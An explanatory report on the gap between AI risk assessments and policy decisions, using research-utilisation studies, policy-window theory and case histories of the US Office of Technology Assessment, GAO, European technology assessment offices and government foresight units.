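# Why AI risk assessments fail to reach decision-makers, and which transfer mechanisms work

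## What must happen between a risk assessment and a decision

A risk assessment is a reasoned account of what harm a technology could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Companies, government institutes, universities and independent research groups write them about AI, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Two older kinds of work are closely related. Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to guide present decisions. Technology assessment is the study, usually for a parliament, of a technology's likely effects and the policy options for dealing with them.

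A risk assessment changes nothing until a decision-maker acts on it, meaning a person or body able to change a budget, a rule or a company's plans. A finance ministry or a legislature moves money and staff, for instance to open a government laboratory that tests AI models. A parliament, or an agency it has given the power to, makes regulations. A company's executives decide which models to train, when to release them and with what safeguards, and they can change these decisions quickly. A transfer mechanism is the route by which a finding gets from the people who made it to the people who can act on it, such as a briefing, an adviser inside a ministry or a handover of test results. Many findings never reach people who can act on them, a shortfall that people who do foresight for governments call the "impact gap".

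### Five steps, and how findings get lost

In a hypothetical case, researchers find that a new model lets a person with little training break into hospital computer networks. Five things have to happen before a government acts on this finding.

1. Someone with a part in the decision receives the finding. A post on a research website does not count if nobody in the health ministry reads it.
2. That person understands it: what the researchers tested, and how a test differs from a real attack.
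3. That person believes it, though the company that built the model may be calling it hype.
4. Someone turns it into an option, such as a programme to repair hospital software, with a cost, a legal basis and an office to run it.
5. Someone with authority takes up the option while a policy window is open, that is, during a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

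Researchers often stop before the fourth step. Since 2003 Dutch law has required every municipality to write a health policy memorandum every four years and to base it on local epidemiological research. *Knowledge in process* (De Goede, Putters and colleagues, 2010) found that the epidemiologists' assessments generally ended with the conclusion that "something must be done", and that the epidemiologists gave less attention to what to do. Little was known about whether municipalities used the research, even though the law required them to.

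Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the others. About 8% of findings then lead to a decision (0.6^5 = 0.078). If the researchers hire a superb writer and raise the second step to 90%, the share rises to about 12%, which is a worthwhile gain of half as many decisions again. But even a perfect writer would only raise it to 13%, because most findings would still be lost at the other four steps. Researchers gain more by repairing the worst step. If the fourth step succeeds only 10% of the time and the others 60%, about 1.3% of findings lead to a decision, and raising the fourth step to 40% quadruples that share.

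There are few real figures on how often research gets used. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) surveyed social scientists at 55 Canadian universities about what had become of their research over the previous five years. It measured use on a six-rung ladder, and a scholar passed a rung by answering "sometimes" or more often. Of 1,229 scholars, 412 reached the top rung.

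| Rung | What the scholar reported | Scholars who passed | Share of those who passed the rung before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | I sent my results to practitioners | 868 | 71% |
| Cognition | They read and understood my reports | 800 | 92% |
| Reference | They cited my work | 630 | 79% |
| Effort | They tried to adopt my results | 534 | 85% |
| Influence | My results influenced their choices | 460 | 86% |
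| Application | My results led to applications | 412 | 90% |

The biggest loss came at the bottom, where 361 scholars had rarely or never sent their results to anyone outside the university. The one-in-three success rate can't be compared with the 8% above because it counts scholars whose work sometimes got through, rather than individual findings, and is self-reported.

The survey does show that the steps are not independent. Landry and his co-authors measured users' receptivity by asking the scholars how relevant, credible and timely users found their research. Receptivity predicted success on the first five steps. Personal contacts and committee work predicted success on the first two, getting research sent and read, but had no detectable effect on later ones. Surprisingly, designing research around users' needs did not predict success on any step.

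A shared cause such as receptivity can greatly increase the share of findings that lead to a decision, even if the average chance of success at each step stays the same. If half of all offices are receptive, with a 90% chance at each step, and the other half are unreceptive, with a 30% chance, the average is still 60%. But about 30% of findings lead to a decision, nearly all of them in the receptive offices. A group with one report and little time may therefore gain more from choosing a receptive office than from polishing the report. Success at one step can also make success at another less likely. For example, an alarming claim may get a minister's attention but also be harder for the minister to believe.

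### What counts as using research

The five steps assume that a finding arrives to settle a pending decision. Carol Weiss, who studied how American officials used social research, thought this seldom happened. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) sets out seven ways of understanding "use". Later writers usually work with fewer, and three matter most here. In instrumental use, a finding directly changes a specific decision, as when a minister reads the hospital study and funds the repair programme. In conceptual use, a finding changes how people understand a problem, but no one can trace a decision to it. In symbolic use, people cite a finding to justify a position they have already taken.

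Weiss held that research needs "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" to influence a decision directly. In her account, officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", a line Conaway quotes from a 1977 article. She did not think this was always good. Ideas that reach government gradually over years can be oversimplified or wrong by the time they arrive, a result she called "endarkenment".

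Formal instrumental use is rare. According to the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), US programmes whose funding depended on evidence that they worked made up less than 0.2% of non-military discretionary spending in fiscal 2011. The council's committee viewed symbolic use more favourably than most, arguing that an official who argues from evidence, even in bad faith, makes it harder for opponents to ignore evidence in reply.

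This makes the effect of research hard to evaluate, because counting only traceable decisions misses much of what research does, while accepting "raised awareness" as success means an evaluator will never find a failure.

### Policy windows

The fifth step depends on timing, and the standard account of this comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. He described three streams that run through politics more or less separately. The problem stream consists of conditions that people want government to fix. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists develop, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. When the three meet, a window opens, and policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people who put time and money into a cause, try to attach their proposal to the problem of the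 day.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that specialists may have to produce solutions before officials turn to the problem, because attention often moves on before anyone can work up options from scratch. Most opportunities for policy change pass without being used.

A disaster does not open a policy window by itself. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, Signé (2026) reviews work by Thomas Birkland, who found that the effect of a crisis depends on whether its causes and harms are clear and whether organised groups are ready to act on it. Signé also distinguishes two windows that people often confuse. An issue gets onto the agenda in the first, as when a parliament holds a hearing on AI risk. A government adopts a policy in the second, which involves different actors and more bargaining. In a study by Daniel Schiff that Signé cites, public attention to AI on social media drew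 the attention of the US Congress when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics.

Scholars apply the terms of Kingdon's framework loosely and do not all mean the same thing by them, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis concede in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. A policy window is also easy to find after a law has passed, so the useful test when judging a case is whether someone identified the window beforehand, or at least had a proposal ready before it opened.

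### Why influence is hard to prove

To show that a finding caused a decision, we would have to know what the decision-maker would have done without it, and nobody observes that. Government decisions involve many people who have to build coalitions and reconcile values, so there is rarely one person whose mind a report could have changed. Officials' own accounts are also poor evidence. The National Research Council committee noted that officials probably cannot draw sharp lines between the ways they use knowledge.

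Researchers are no better at showing that their own work was used. *Factors enhancing the level of utilisation of research knowledge on ecosystems* covers projects funded by a Swiss research programme. Project members claimed more use of their work than their evidence supported, and many of their examples showed only that they had handed something over. They could describe what happened next in more detail in interviews, so part of the problem was poor record-keeping.

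Some evidence that an assessment influenced a decision is stronger than a claim of credit. A dated document can show that the finding arrived before the decision. A law may repeat the assessment's distinctive wording or an unusual threshold. An official may admit to changing their mind, which is stronger evidence than a polite thank-you. The strongest evidence is a comparison with similar officials who never received the finding, which usually requires an experiment.

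### How much of the known risk has reached the rules

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) tried to measure the gap by starting with the rules. Franklin took 21 governance instruments, including the EU's AI Act, the safety policies of Anthropic and other AI companies, and the Bletchley Declaration that governments signed at a summit in 2023. Each was scored against 29 kinds of risk in eight domains, with 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention without any operative provision (such as in a preamble), 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement.

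Franklin assessed 168 pairings of an instrument with one of eight risk domains. The assessment found nothing about the risk in 58% of the pairings, only a mention in 30%, substantive provisions in 10%, and enforcement in 2%. Almost all of the enforcement was in two EU laws. AI alignment and control risks had the highest average score, 1.04 out of 3, and economic risks had the lowest, 0.30.

It is easy to read too much into these percentages. Franklin alone chose the instruments and categories and did the scoring, but published the excerpts and reasoning so that others could check them. Every instrument counts equally, so a company policy counts as much as an EU-wide law. Each document can't be expected to cover every risk, and one strong law could govern a risk that the other twenty documents don't address. The count also excludes older laws on employment or banking. CSET's *Mapping the AI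 Governance Landscape* avoids having to pick 21 documents, because researchers at Georgetown University and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used an AI model to classify more than 950. They chose the model by comparing five models with human reviewers on six documents, which is a limited check.

The count has a more basic limit for this question. It can't distinguish a rule-writer who never heard of a risk from one who heard of it and decided not to act, because both leave the cell blank.

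### Four diagnoses

People who work on AI policy disagree about which of the two is more common. Some campaigners who meet ministers and diplomats think the problem lies at the first step. They say most officials have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, rather than having heard the case and rejected it. By their account, few people do this work, industry gets most of the meetings, and campaigners who do get a meeting often leave out the worst risks in order to look respectable. They add that a single half-hour meeting would not be enough, because officials tend to act only after several independent people have told them the same thing. This explanation is plausible, but it also favours the campaigners' own organisations, whose work is meeting officials.

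In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalled unsuccessful conversations about AI policy. He wrote that AI had looked to most policymakers like the latest consumer app, and that it was hard to persuade them that anything beyond a hands-off approach made sense. He also granted that good policies were hard to design while nobody knew what shape AI's effects would take.

Anton Leicht, in *Powerless Predictions*, blames the fourth step. By 2025 forecasters had produced detailed and often accurate pictures of AI progress, and plenty of organisations were lobbying, but almost nobody was turning the forecasts into political strategy. Leicht cites several defeats as evidence. In 2024 the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that singled out models by the amount of computing used to train them. Leicht thinks advocates should have foreseen how imprecise that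 measure would become, and that ties to one party would endanger President Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration repealed. Leicht wants each organisation to commit to one forecast and prepare for the political opening it implies. A group that expects mass job losses would ally itself with unions now. However, Leicht is explaining these defeats in hindsight, and the only success cited is the partial progress advocates have made by presenting AI as a matter of national security.

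Jack Clark (2025) argues in *Import AI 410* that the obstacle is getting decision-makers to believe the warning. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously but thinks that people who warn of it "often don't recognize how completely crazy they sound". He imagines a senior official who is dealing with a land war, a trade crisis and several terrorist plots when an earnest young person with a PhD says that something like a god will arrive in two years. The official consults other experts. Some call the technology worthless, others call it important but want no regulation, and a few expect it to kill everyone. Warning of catastrophe therefore makes the messenger less credible, whether or not the warning is true.

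Clark's essay also makes much of the case for a fourth view, that incentives and jurisdiction block action whatever officials know. Export controls anger a large industry. A new government institute takes staff or money from other deserving causes. In talks over voluntary commitments, companies have more people and better information than officials do, and an official who gets a deal will be accused of capture. An official's reward for success is the absence of a catastrophe that most people never believed in. Leicht agrees that, outside short windows, economic and geopolitical motives outweigh advocacy. On jurisdiction, Franklin adds that rules cluster around risks that existing bodies already have the tools to handle, while addressing job losses would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together.

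More than one of these explanations can be true, but they imply different remedies. If officials have not heard the finding, a plain briefing should change what they do. If Leicht is right, the same finding will be more likely to influence a decision when it comes with a proposal drafted before the event that makes it urgent. If Clark is right, the wording and the messenger should matter even when the content stays the same. And if incentives are decisive, well-informed officials will go on doing nothing except where action requires little sacrifice and one office has the power to take it.

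### Five questions for any case

The same five questions allow a comparison between cases as different as a parliamentary report and a warning from inside a company.

1. Who received the finding? A named office with power over the matter is a different recipient from "policymakers".
2. What did the sender ask them to do? Without a request it is hard to tell refusal from indifference.
3. What did they decide? The answer may be a budget line, a rule or a changed release date, and it may be nothing.
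4. How long did it take? A decision after ten years may be a success for a dam and a failure for an AI model that its makers will replace within months.
5. What shows that the finding made the difference? The sender's own account is the weakest answer, and often the only one on offer.

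## Technology assessment offices in the United States and Europe

A technology assessment office is a small research staff that works for a parliament rather than the executive. The best known was the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created by law in October 1972 and closed in September 1995. OTA published about 750 assessments, background papers and shorter studies, on subjects ranging from nuclear waste to police body armour.

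Members of Congress wanted the office because they felt outmatched. The Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, quotes a senator who complained in 1963 that committees often got their advice on scientific programmes from the same scientists who had thought up the programmes and would spend the money. In the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher said Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

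### From request to report

An assessment usually began with conversations between OTA staff and the staff of a congressional committee. The committee's chair then sent a formal request, usually jointly with the senior member of the minority party. OTA staff checked whether they had the people for the job and whether both parties were interested in it. The director then took a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, made up of six senators and six representatives split equally between the parties, and the Board decided whether to go ahead.

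Next, OTA picked an advisory panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, which met two or three times. OTA wanted a wide range of views and criticism of its drafts, so it did not ask the panel to agree, and it kept responsibility for the conclusions. Staff and contractors gathered data, held workshops and wrote a draft, which outside reviewers criticised. The Board had to authorise the report's release. The committees that had requested the study then got the full report, and every member of Congress got a summary. A full assessment took one to two years, according to *The OTA Legacy*, an archive that OTA's staff compiled as the office closed.

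The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) set out options and the likely consequences of each in its reports, and left the choice to Congress. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, says in Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that only the first assessment made recommendations and that OTA came to see this as a mistake. Contractors wrote several of the early reports, which congressional staff found too abstract. OTA's own employees then took over the writing. They also condensed each report into a one-page "Senator-sized summary", and Blair remembers some that were double-spaced in larger type.

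This procedure almost completely handled the first of the five steps between a finding and a decision, because the recipient had asked for the report. The bipartisan Board and the mixed panels made the findings easier to believe. The options covered part of the fourth step, though someone in Congress still had to turn one into a bill. The weak point was timing, because an assessment took a year or two and a policy window can open and close in that time.

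OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, wanted more foresight and drew up a list of priorities for the office to study before anyone asked. According to Blair, the committee chairs on the Board disliked the idea because every study on the list took staff away from work a committee wanted right away. Peterson's successor, Jack Gibbons, looked for a compromise between setting priorities in advance and meeting the committees' immediate requests.

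Some accounts put OTA's staff at 143 and others at about 200. The lower figure is the legal cap on "staff employees" that Congress set for fiscal years 1985 to 1995. The higher figure comes from OTA itself and includes temporary staff. About two-thirds of the 200 were researchers, and about 40% of those researchers were temporary. Subtracting these roughly 53 people leaves 147, close to the cap. Budget documents give 193 for 1992 and 210 for 1993, and the Congressional Research Service suspects that OTA had started to count contractors.

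### The polygraph study

The best-documented link between an OTA report and a law concerns the polygraph, or "lie detector", which records breathing, blood pressure and the skin's electrical response while an examiner asks questions. On 3 February 1983 Jack Brooks, chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations, asked OTA to review the evidence on whether polygraphs work. Frank Horton, the committee's senior Republican, backed the request. They excluded privacy, ethical and constitutional questions from the review.

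Polygraph testing soon became an urgent subject. On 11 March President Reagan issued a directive that let agencies penalise employees who refused a polygraph test during a leak investigation. In June the Defense Department proposed to go further and use the tests to screen people before giving them access to certain secrets, and at random afterwards.

OTA presented its findings at a hearing on 19 October, eight and a half months after the request, and published them in November as *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983). Most of the research concerned criminal investigations, in which police have already narrowed down the suspects and can ask about details that only the culprit would know. In 28 acceptable studies, the share of guilty people whom examiners correctly identified ranged from 17% to 100%. OTA found only four studies of employee screening, all seriously flawed, and none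 addressed validity.

OTA also calculated what would happen if the test were right 95% of the time and 50 of 1,000 employees were guilty. It would pick out about 47 of the guilty (0.95 × 50 = 47.5) and about 47 of the 950 innocent (0.05 × 950 = 47.5), so half of those who failed would be innocent. That share rises as guilt gets rarer. With a single spy among the 1,000, about 50 innocent people would fail.

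Congress acted on polygraphs several times in the following years, but not all of those actions were due to OTA. In July 1983, three months before OTA reported, Brooks won an amendment that blocked the Defense Department's plan until the following April. In November his committee, the House Committee on Government Operations, urged the administration to drop the new policies. Its report, *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983), relies heavily on OTA's findings. But the committee had concluded in 1965 and again in 1976 that science did not support the polygraph. OTA gave Brooks better evidence for a view that he and his committee already held, which looks much like symbolic use.

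The administration gave way on wider polygraph testing in 1984, as Time's *Big Brother backs down* reported. This too has a rival explanation, because Secretary of State George Shultz and James Baker, then the White House chief of staff, had opposed the testing from inside the administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Held Unaware of Lie Test Scope*.

The U.S. Congress's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* dates from 27 June 1988, more than four and a half years after OTA's report. It restricts private employers but exempts the government, although Brooks had asked about the government. By 1988, American employers and agencies were giving about two million polygraph tests a year, and private employers gave 90% of them.

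OTA's influence is easiest to see in the Senate's version of the bill. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988) quotes OTA on the lack of evidence for screening. It also repeats the figure of 47 innocent people in every 1,000, without giving its source or OTA's assumption that 5% were guilty. More importantly, the senators sorted tests by the evidence for them. They banned applicant screening and random testing, but allowed tests under strict conditions when an employer was investigating a specific loss. OTA had made the same distinction. The bill that the House had passed in 1987 instead banned private-sector tests and exempted two industries.

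There is fairly good evidence that OTA influenced which tests the law bans, but much weaker evidence that Congress would not have legislated without OTA. Members had introduced almost 50 bills on the subject since the early 1970s, twelve states already barred most private employers from asking for a test, and the American Medical Association told the senators that the polygraph did only somewhat better than chance. The final Act also included some industry exemptions, such as one for applicants for security guard jobs, as the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Limits on Lie Detector Tests* reported. Even so, it eliminated 85% of the tests then given, according to Cross (1989) in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*.

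### Two vaccines

A second case was quicker. When Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, in 1965, it excluded vaccines and other preventive care. In April 1978 OTA began a small study of what a new vaccine against pneumococcal pneumonia would cost and save. The study grew into *A Review of Selected Federal Vaccine and Immunization Policies*, published in 1979. Congress changed the law in December 1980, and on 1 July 1981 Medicare began to pay the full reasonable charge for the vaccine, the first preventive technology it covered.

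The dates fit, and OTA's *Update of Federal Activities Regarding the Use of Pneumococcal Vaccine* (1984) records that Congress referred to the 1979 report in its deliberations. OTA also wrote the 1979 report, so this account of its influence needs some independent support.

The case of influenza shows that a favourable OTA report was not enough to get a vaccine covered. The 1979 report had noted that flu vaccine was probably cost-effective too. Early in 1980 a House committee asked for the same kind of analysis, and in December 1981 OTA delivered *Cost Effectiveness of Influenza Vaccination*, which used a similar computer model for the same age group. Members of Congress repeatedly introduced bills to cover the vaccine, but Medicare did not cover it for all older people until 1993, according to *Adult Immunization Priorities in the United States*. That was about twelve years after it covered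 the pneumonia vaccine. Nobody can say whether the pneumonia vaccine would have been covered without a favourable report.

Medicare's decision to pay for the pneumonia vaccine also achieved less than it might have. By 1984 OTA estimated that only 20% to 25% of people over 65 had received the vaccine, and it concluded that the government would have to do more than pay for it.

### What committees did with the reports

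Blair describes two other successes. In the 1980s, OTA found that the government could deregulate the electricity system without causing it to fail, provided that the change was careful. Blair recalls that Representative John Dingell, who was hearing from furious utilities, was especially grateful. During the later fight over the Clean Air Act, OTA's analysts worked out for both sides of a committee how particular clauses would affect particular states. Blair ran OTA's energy programme, so these are an insider's recollections. The Clean Air example is still interesting because the help came after the report, when the staff who had written it were available to answer questions about draft clauses.

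*Can Congress Do Policy Analysis* (Patashnik, 2019), however, summarizes empirical studies of instrumental use in Congress as a whole, which uniformly find that policy reports have little independent effect on what Congress decides. Patashnik thinks this verdict holds Congress to an unrealistic standard. The polygraph case suggests why. An evaluator who counted only reports that changed votes by themselves would have to call that case a failure, even though OTA's categories seem to have ended up in a bill.

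Weiss (1989), in *Congressional committees as users of analysis*, interviewed committee staff. They knew of a great deal of analysis and used it mainly for political advantage. But they also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues, and they valued it more when they trusted the source and understood its motives. Weiss found little sign that analysis led them to rethink a problem, which is surprising because ten years earlier Weiss had argued that research mostly works by prompting such rethinking. Committee staff may be too focused on the next vote for analysis to have this effect.

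Members read the reports less than their staff did. Blair says that some senators read them and that staff on the committees that commissioned them "devoured" them, but that this happened less often in individual members' offices.

### The complaints

Slowness was probably the most common complaint about OTA, from supporters as well as opponents. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often came well after decisions had been made. OTA's defenders answered that committees did not have to wait for the final report, because staff testified, gave briefings and wrote memoranda during the study. At its busiest, OTA testified more than once a week. The polygraph study supports the defenders, but it reviewed existing research on a single question. A study of the nation's energy future, for example, could not have been done as quickly.

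Critics also thought that OTA duplicated other offices. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the 1995 bill that removed its funding, argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had science staff who could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, and that the Research Service was busy answering members' requests. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, were another possible replacement. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that the Academies usually produce a consensus on what Congress should do, while many members want options with pros and cons.

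Blair's *After the Fall* (2013) reports that the Research Service never took up OTA's mission after the closure and that an expected rise in the use of the Academies was short-lived. Within six years, Congress asked GAO to try technology assessment. This is hard to reconcile with Packard's argument that OTA duplicated other offices' work, because closing a duplicate office should have left no noticeable gap.

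Accusations of bias did the most to turn people against OTA. In a 1980 book, the journalist Donald Lambro called its studies a vehicle for Senator Edward Kennedy, a founding member of the Board. The dispute worsened in 1984, when a background paper by Ash Carter, later secretary of defense, cast doubt on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of caring more about discrediting the programme than about balanced analysis. Gibbons had three analysts review the paper, and they advised against withdrawing it. Heritage objected that the reviewers were themselves unsympathetic to missile defence.

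Blair replies that Carter asked only whether the shield would work as first planned, and that the evidence showed it would not. Heritage had praised OTA's quality controls in the same publication. Richard Sclove, writing for the Wilson Center, made the subtler criticism that OTA encouraged the belief that policy analysis can be objective. Someone has to decide which effects of a technology to study, and those decisions involve value judgments even when the Board has equal numbers from each party.

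### Why being useful did not save it

In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to shrink the government and began with Congress's own staff. Representative Packard told the House, "I admit OTA has done a good job", but proposed to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) anyway. Representative Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired OTA's board, tried to move a smaller OTA into the Congressional Research Service. Representative Henry Hyde, who supported the idea, said the move would cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs and reduce its budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate's appropriations committee feared that the merger would damage the Research Service, and the merger did not happen.

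OTA's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) records that every Board member, from both parties, defended the office. Kennedy writes in the report, "We won hands down on the merits, but we lost narrowly on the politics".

Blair gives three reasons for the defeat. First, OTA's users were the leaders of the standing committees, and the many newcomers elected in 1994 had never heard of it. Second, closing it was a convenient symbol. OTA took only about 1% of the legislative branch's budget, but members who closed it could say they had abolished an entire agency, whereas GAO lost far more people in those years and survived. Third, OTA was slow. Blair doubts that the missile defence reports were decisive. Gibbons seems to have put more weight on politics, and warned in 2005 that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies kept inconveniencing vested interests.

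OTA's inflation-adjusted budget kept growing until 1992, well after the missile defence row, which fits Blair's view. It does not prove that view, because the Republicans who resented those reports did not control both houses until 1995. Either way, OTA's usefulness protected it only among the people who had used it. Its procedure ran from committee chair to Board and back to committee chair, which was very good at reaching people with power but left OTA with few supporters when those people lost their chairs.

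### What GAO took over

In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. Three senators asked for a study of technologies for border control, and GAO chose biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition. It used its ordinary audit procedures, and the National Academies helped it convene two meetings that brought in 35 outside experts. Three outsiders, Robert Fri, Granger Morgan and William Stiles, evaluated the trial in October 2002, and GAO published its report the following month.

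Budget negotiators from both houses later wrote that the evaluation work of those two years had "generally concluded" that a technology assessment capacity would help key committees deal with complex technical issues faster and better. Congress was slow to fund one. Two bills to set up a permanent function at GAO failed in 2004, and the House rejected an amendment to give GAO $30 million for a new centre. GAO first received regular funding for the work, $2.5 million, in the 2008 budget. It published 16 technology assessments from 2002 to April 2020, whereas OTA had published up to 55 reports of all kinds in a single year.

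Blair thinks that GAO has no equivalent of OTA's Board, which set priorities and kept OTA's work close to Congress's agenda, and that auditing overshadows GAO's other work. GAO has since expanded its technology assessment work. In January 2019, at Congress's urging, it announced a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which started with 49 people and planned to grow to 100 to 140. The team also audits federal science programmes and gives committees technical help.

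Some members still wanted OTA back, and in 2018 Congress ordered a review of whether it needed a separate office for advice on science and technology. The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises on how government works, published the review in October 2019. The Academy found that Congress had become less able to absorb advice of any kind. Committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and hearings by 63% between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s. The Academy recommended that GAO and the Research Service do more, and that Congress create a small office under a science and technology adviser, who would help committees recruit experts and look out for emerging issues.

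The panel did not evaluate reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Michael McCord, a panel member, explained that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that", and doubted that support for a new OTA would last. His doubt is reasonable given OTA's history, but the reasoning is also circular, since Congress had requested the review partly because some members wanted to change course. The House included $6 million for OTA in its 2020 spending bill, but the final act left it out. The 1972 law that created OTA remains in force, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it.

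GAO used this method in its April 2025 assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects, which found that companies generally did not report details of their energy and water use. GAO offered policymakers options, such as encouraging better reporting, but made no recommendations. When GAO makes a recommendation in an audit, the agency concerned has to tell Congress what it is doing about it, and GAO tracks the result. Offering options instead protects the analysts from charges of taking sides, but because nobody has to respond to an option, it is hard to find out whether anyone acted on their work.

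### The European offices

In his farewell speech, Houghton named Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden among the places that had already copied or adapted OTA. The European offices went on to flourish after OTA closed.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) started in 1989 with money from donors and became permanent in 2001. Its best-known product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages that a member can read on the way to a debate. Doctoral students on short fellowships write many POSTnotes, and outside experts review the drafts. Like OTA, POST makes no recommendations, and members of both houses sit on its board.

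The German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment (TAB), founded in 1990, uses methods closer to OTA's. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract. Parliamentary committees propose subjects, and a group with a member from each party chooses among them. The studies are often long.

The Rathenau Institute, founded in 1986 and funded by the Dutch ministry of education and science, has a wider role because it tries to stimulate public debate as well as inform parliament. It also has more freedom to choose its subjects. This gives it the room for foresight that Peterson wanted at OTA, but the institute has to find an audience for any study that no committee has requested.

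These offices do different things, so counting the laws they influenced would be a poor way to compare them. TAMI, a European research project that reported in 2004, proposed a broader typology of impact that combines three kinds of effect with three kinds of issue.

| Issue | Adds to knowledge | Forms opinions | Starts action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Scientific assessment | Agenda setting | Reframing of the debate |
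| Society | Mapping of social conflicts | Mediation between opponents | New ways of making decisions |
| Policy | Analysis of policies | Restructuring of the policy debate | A decision |

OTA's calculation about innocent people who fail a polygraph belongs in the top left cell, and the 1988 Act in the bottom right. The typology is useful for describing an office's routine work, since most of what POST or the Rathenau Institute does would otherwise not count as impact. It is a rather lenient test of success, because only the bottom right cell clearly requires that somebody with power made a decision about the policy, and an office can point to examples of the other eight in almost any year. OTA could have filled in most of the table in 1994, a year before Congress closed the office.

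## Government foresight units

A foresight unit is a team of officials, usually a small one, that studies possible futures for its own government. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mostly waited for a congressional committee to ask it a question, whereas foresight units also study subjects that nobody has asked about. They may therefore have an analysis ready when a policy window opens, but they have to find someone who wants it.

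Foresight work has three main parts. In horizon scanning, staff look for early signs of change, such as a new technology or a fall in births. They then write scenarios, which describe several different futures built around whatever seems both important and uncertain. In a stress test, they ask how well a policy would work in each scenario. The OECD's *Building Anticipatory Capacity with Strategic Foresight in Government* describes a 2007 stress test of obesity policy by Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. The office tested 17 policy responses in four scenarios covering the next 40 years and found that some existing policies were not robust enough. Stress tests are the part of foresight closest to a decision, because they start from a policy that some office is already responsible for.

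A foresight unit can sit at the centre of government near the prime minister, inside a ministry (often defence), or beside the legislature, like the foresight centre that GAO created in 2018. *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) compares these arrangements. The Government Office for Science commissioned the study from the School of International Futures, which advises governments on foresight. The study found that closeness to power affected a unit's influence, but that other departments thought central units were out of touch with their daily pressures. In every country studied, the unit needed a broker, either a powerful individual or another office, to connect it with policymakers.

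### What obliges anyone to respond

A minister can ignore a scenario without having to reject it, so it matters a great deal whether anything makes officials reply. The table shows whether anything did in four countries when the School reported in April 2021.

| Country | Main bodies | What pushes officials to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Prime Minister's Office; parliament's Committee for the Future | The government reports on the future once a term, and the committee answers |
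| Singapore | Centre for Strategic Futures; a foresight unit under the finance ministry | Senior backing, and promotion rules that reward foresight skills |
| Canada | Policy Horizons Canada | Oversight by a committee of top civil servants |
| Britain | Government Office for Science; teams in departments | No comparable duty; top civil servants discuss long-term issues at monthly seminars |

Finland comes closest to a duty to reply. Once in each term of government, the Prime Minister's Office produces a Government Report on the Future, with help from ministries, research institutes and the public. The Committee for the Future, a standing parliamentary committee of 17 members established in 1993, reviews and responds to the report. The 12 ministries also review the problems and possible solutions in their own fields a year before each election. The timing is good because an election is one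 of the few policy windows that officials can plan for years ahead.

Still, although the committee must answer the report, nobody has to act on it. Even Finland, whose institutions are the best connected, had trouble getting foresight information to the right people. Its National Audit Office found in 2022 that the government needed to coordinate this information better for it to support strategic decisions, according to the OECD.

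Singapore relies more on civil service careers. Its Centre for Strategic Futures, which sits close to the prime minister's office, opened in 2009 or 2010, depending on the account. Civil servants learn foresight early, and it counts toward promotion. Peter Ho, who held senior posts across the government over 34 years, pressed for long-term thinking in all of them. The unit under the finance ministry has a mandate to build futures work into ministries' budgeting, which sounds like the strongest link to a decision in any of the four countries. But the School of International Futures also reports that it found no treasury using its powers to make a government consider the long term before deciding where to invest. The mandate may protect money for foresight more than it helps foresight guide other spending.

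Policy Horizons Canada became a foresight centre in 2010, after years as a more traditional government think tank. The Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, has a seat on its steering committee and connects its work to ordinary policy-making. Policy Horizons began studying social trends while departments were still mainly interested in the economy and national security, so it had analysis ready when officials later began to worry about those trends. Specialists should work this way according to the theory of policy windows, though the School does not name a decision that followed.

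Britain has repeatedly set up units at the centre of government and then closed them. Edward Heath created the Central Policy Review Staff in 1971, and it lasted until 1983. Tony Blair's Strategy Unit looked as far as 50 years ahead and closed in 2010. In 2012 a parliamentary committee complained that ministers made policy "for short-term reasons", and in 2015 it still found horizon scanning "disjointed". A foresight programme that began in the trade and industry department in 1993 survived and became the foresight team in the Government Office for Science. Closeness to a prime minister seems to give a unit influence but also to make its survival depend on that prime minister.

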